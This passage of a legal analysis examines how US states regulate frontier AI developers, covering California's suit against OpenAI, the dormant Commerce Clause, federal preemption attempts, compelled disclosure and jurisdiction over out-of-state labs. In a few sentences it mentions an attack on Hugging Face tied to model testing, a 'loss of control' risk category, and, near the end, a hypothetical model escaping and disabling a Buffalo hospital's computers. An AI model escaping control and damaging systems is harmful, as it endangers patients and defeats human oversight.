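States can also use laws that weren't written for AI. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, accuses the company of "knowingly developing and testing" advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). California is suing under a general law against unfair and fraudulent business practices and also argues that OpenAI created a public nuisance.

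That law has no compute threshold or revenue test, and the conduct at issue is testing, so the state doesn't have to show that OpenAI sold the model. A lab that keeps its models in-house could face a similar suit if it endangered the public. However, a court will decide only after the event which safeguards were adequate, whereas SB 53 specifies in advance what developers must publish. OpenAI could also argue that the legislature addressed this subject in SB 53 and chose narrower duties.

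### Whether the laws burden interstate commerce too much

The clause that lets Congress regulate interstate commerce also limits the states. Courts infer from it that a state may not discriminate against other states' businesses or excessively burden interstate trade, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. Lawyers call this limit the dormant Commerce Clause.

SB 53 treats developers from every state alike. The RAISE Act mostly does too, but it exempts academic research only at accredited colleges "in New York State". If a Massachusetts university trained a frontier model partly on computers near Albany, it would have a good argument that the exemption is discriminatory. A court could extend or remove the exemption without striking down the rest of the law.

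A state law that doesn't discriminate against interstate commerce is still invalid if its burden on that commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". The Supreme Court set out this test in *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Arizona had ordered a melon grower to pack its cantaloupes in the state so that the boxes would show where they came from. The grower already packed them 31 miles away in California, and a new packing shed would have cost about $200,000. The Court ruled for the grower.

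The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in AI companies, has argued that state laws on model development are vulnerable under this test. It says states should punish harmful uses of AI within their borders and leave the development of models to Congress. A developer can't easily train one model for California and another for Ohio, so a single state's rules can govern a product sold nationwide. The firm also stresses the cost to small start-ups.

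*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) is the main obstacle to this argument. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in very small pens. Californians eat about 13% of the country's pork, and nearly all of it comes from other states, so the ban in effect regulated how farmers in Iowa and North Carolina built their barns. The producers expected it to raise their costs by about 9%. All nine justices rejected the idea that a state law is almost automatically invalid because it has large effects elsewhere, and five voted to dismiss the case.

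The justices were less united about the *Pike* test. Three members of the majority thought judges had no way to weigh money against animal welfare, but six of the nine justices accepted that courts can make that comparison. Four of the six would have let the pork producers' claim proceed, while the other two thought the producers had not shown a substantial enough burden. A developer with good evidence of high costs could therefore still bring a case.

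Developers would struggle to find that evidence in SB 53. A state's paperwork would have to add almost $13 million to the cost of a $140 million training run to match the 9% increase that pork producers expected. The revenue test also weakens a16z's point about start-ups, because it exempts start-ups from the expensive duties. California also has an unusually strong local interest to weigh against the burden, since many of the leading labs work there and an accident might harm their neighbours first.

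Challengers would have a better case if state laws conflicted. In 1959 the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois law that required curved mudguards on trucks, partly because Arkansas required straight ones. The California and New York laws don't conflict in this way. For example, a developer that reports an incident within 72 hours satisfies both. A conflict would arise if one state required developers to train models to refuse certain requests and another forbade it, because no single model could satisfy both.

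The dormant Commerce Clause helps a self-supplying lab least. If the lab argued that Congress cannot regulate it because it trades with nobody, it would struggle to claim that a state law burdens its interstate trade.

### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

A valid federal law preempts, or overrides, a state law that conflicts with it. Congress has not passed a law that preempts SB 53 or the RAISE Act, so the Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws in other ways.

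On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". The order's rationale is that a patchwork of state rules holds back innovation, according to Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*. It directed the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and she did so in a Justice Department memo of 9 January 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force*. The order also gave the Commerce Department until 11 March 2026 to identify "onerous" state laws.

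An executive order can't repeal a state law, so these lawyers need an existing legal ground to sue on. The order also makes states with onerous AI laws ineligible for certain leftover money from a federal broadband programme. A state could argue that only Congress may add such a condition to federal spending.

The administration first targeted Colorado, whose law against algorithmic discrimination was the only state AI law the order named, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). xAI sued over the law on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case later that month. In *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026), Proskauer thought this was the first federal attempt to void a state AI law since the order.

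The department based its complaint on equal protection rather than preemption, arguing that Colorado's law violated the constitutional guarantee by requiring some forms of discrimination and authorising others (Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026)). Colorado replaced the law in May, before any court had ruled. The equal protection argument would be little use against SB 53, which contains nothing about race or sex, and the department does not appear to have sued over California's or New York's frontier law.

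In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no such authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The group is probably right, because a policy statement lacks the force of law, unless the commission can cite a statute that already conflicts with the state law.

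Congress clearly could override both state laws for companies engaged in commerce. The draft Great American AI Act would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). The bill's wording matters because the Supreme Court held in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), a sports betting case, that Congress may not simply order states not to pass a law. Congress has to regulate private parties instead, for example by giving developers a right to be free of state rules on training.

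Congress can preempt state law only by using one of its constitutional powers. If the commerce power doesn't cover a lab that supplies its own compute, Congress can't use that power to exempt the lab from California's law.

The FRONTIER Act is narrower than the draft. It would block new state obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but would keep generally applicable laws such as the one behind California's suit against OpenAI. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed in November that stricter state laws should survive as well. Without that change, the bill could widen the gap for labs with no revenue, because it would exempt them from most of the federal duties and might stop states from passing laws to cover them.

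### Forced disclosure and the First Amendment

SB 53 and the RAISE Act mostly require developers to write documents, and the First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak. Courts are lenient toward laws that require sellers to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what they sell, a phrase from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements. A model's release date and the languages it supports easily qualify.

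A company's view of whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon is harder to classify. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled against two of the state's disclosure laws. One made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The other made online businesses write reports on how their services might harm children. The court thought both laws probably went too far because they made companies give opinions on contested subjects. It ruled against the law on children even though the state could keep those reports confidential.

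California can answer that those laws targeted what people say and read online, while SB 53 concerns weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It can also point out that SB 53 lets developers describe their own approach and redact trade secrets. Both are good answers, and the first is probably stronger, because companies routinely give agencies technical judgments about the safety of chemicals and aircraft.

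A lab that sells nothing might have a slightly better First Amendment argument than one with customers. The lenient standard comes from cases about advertising, and a summary of risks from internal use doesn't advertise anything. But if courts applied strict review to every confidential report from a business that wasn't selling anything, much ordinary safety regulation would be in doubt.

The closest test so far concerns another California law, which requires developers to publish information about their training data. The law applies to generative AI systems that are publicly available to Californians, according to the legislature's digest on CalMatters, so it would not apply to a lab that kept its model private. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law compels speech and takes its trade secrets without compensation. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the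 case went on, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. The ruling was preliminary and doesn't settle whether a state can require developers to give opinions about risk.

### Labs that train in another state

California and New York have little trouble covering today's leading AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco and sell to customers in both states. A lab in Texas that trains on its own chips and uses its model only internally is much harder for either state to regulate.

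Coverage under New York's law depends on whether anyone develops or runs the model "in part" in the state. The wording seems to cover the Texas lab if three of its researchers work on the model from Brooklyn, or if it rents some of its chips near Buffalo. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reads the law this way. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the law as applying to developers who make their models available in New York, which would exclude the lab. The broader reading fits the text better, since "developed" would otherwise add nothing to "deployed".

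New York's law doesn't apply to a lab with no people, machines or customers in the state. California's definition has no such limit, but the state's courts presume that its statutes don't govern conduct elsewhere. In *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011), the California Supreme Court refused to apply the state's unfair competition law to overtime that nonresidents had worked in other states, even though their employer was Californian. California's law would probably still cover a San Francisco lab with a data centre in Texas, because its researchers design and direct the training from California.

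The Constitution would stop California from going much further. *Ross* allows a state to set conditions for pork sold within its borders, even if they affect farms elsewhere, but it doesn't allow California to regulate an Iowa farm that sells no pork in California. The Texas lab is like that farm, and California courts would also lack jurisdiction over a company with no connection to the state.

The lab's model might still do harm in New York, for example by escaping and disabling a hospital's computers in Buffalo. New York could apply its own law to damage done there, but it might not be able to sue the lab in its own courts. In *World-Wide Volkswagen v. Woodson* (1980), a family bought a car in New York and had a crash while driving through Oklahoma. The Supreme Court held that Oklahoma's courts had no power over the New York dealer, which did no business in Oklahoma, even though anyone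 could foresee that a car might be driven there. The Texas lab could make the same argument about a model it never meant to release. The hospital could sue in Texas, but only after the attack. Before then, only Texas or Congress could require the lab to take precautions.
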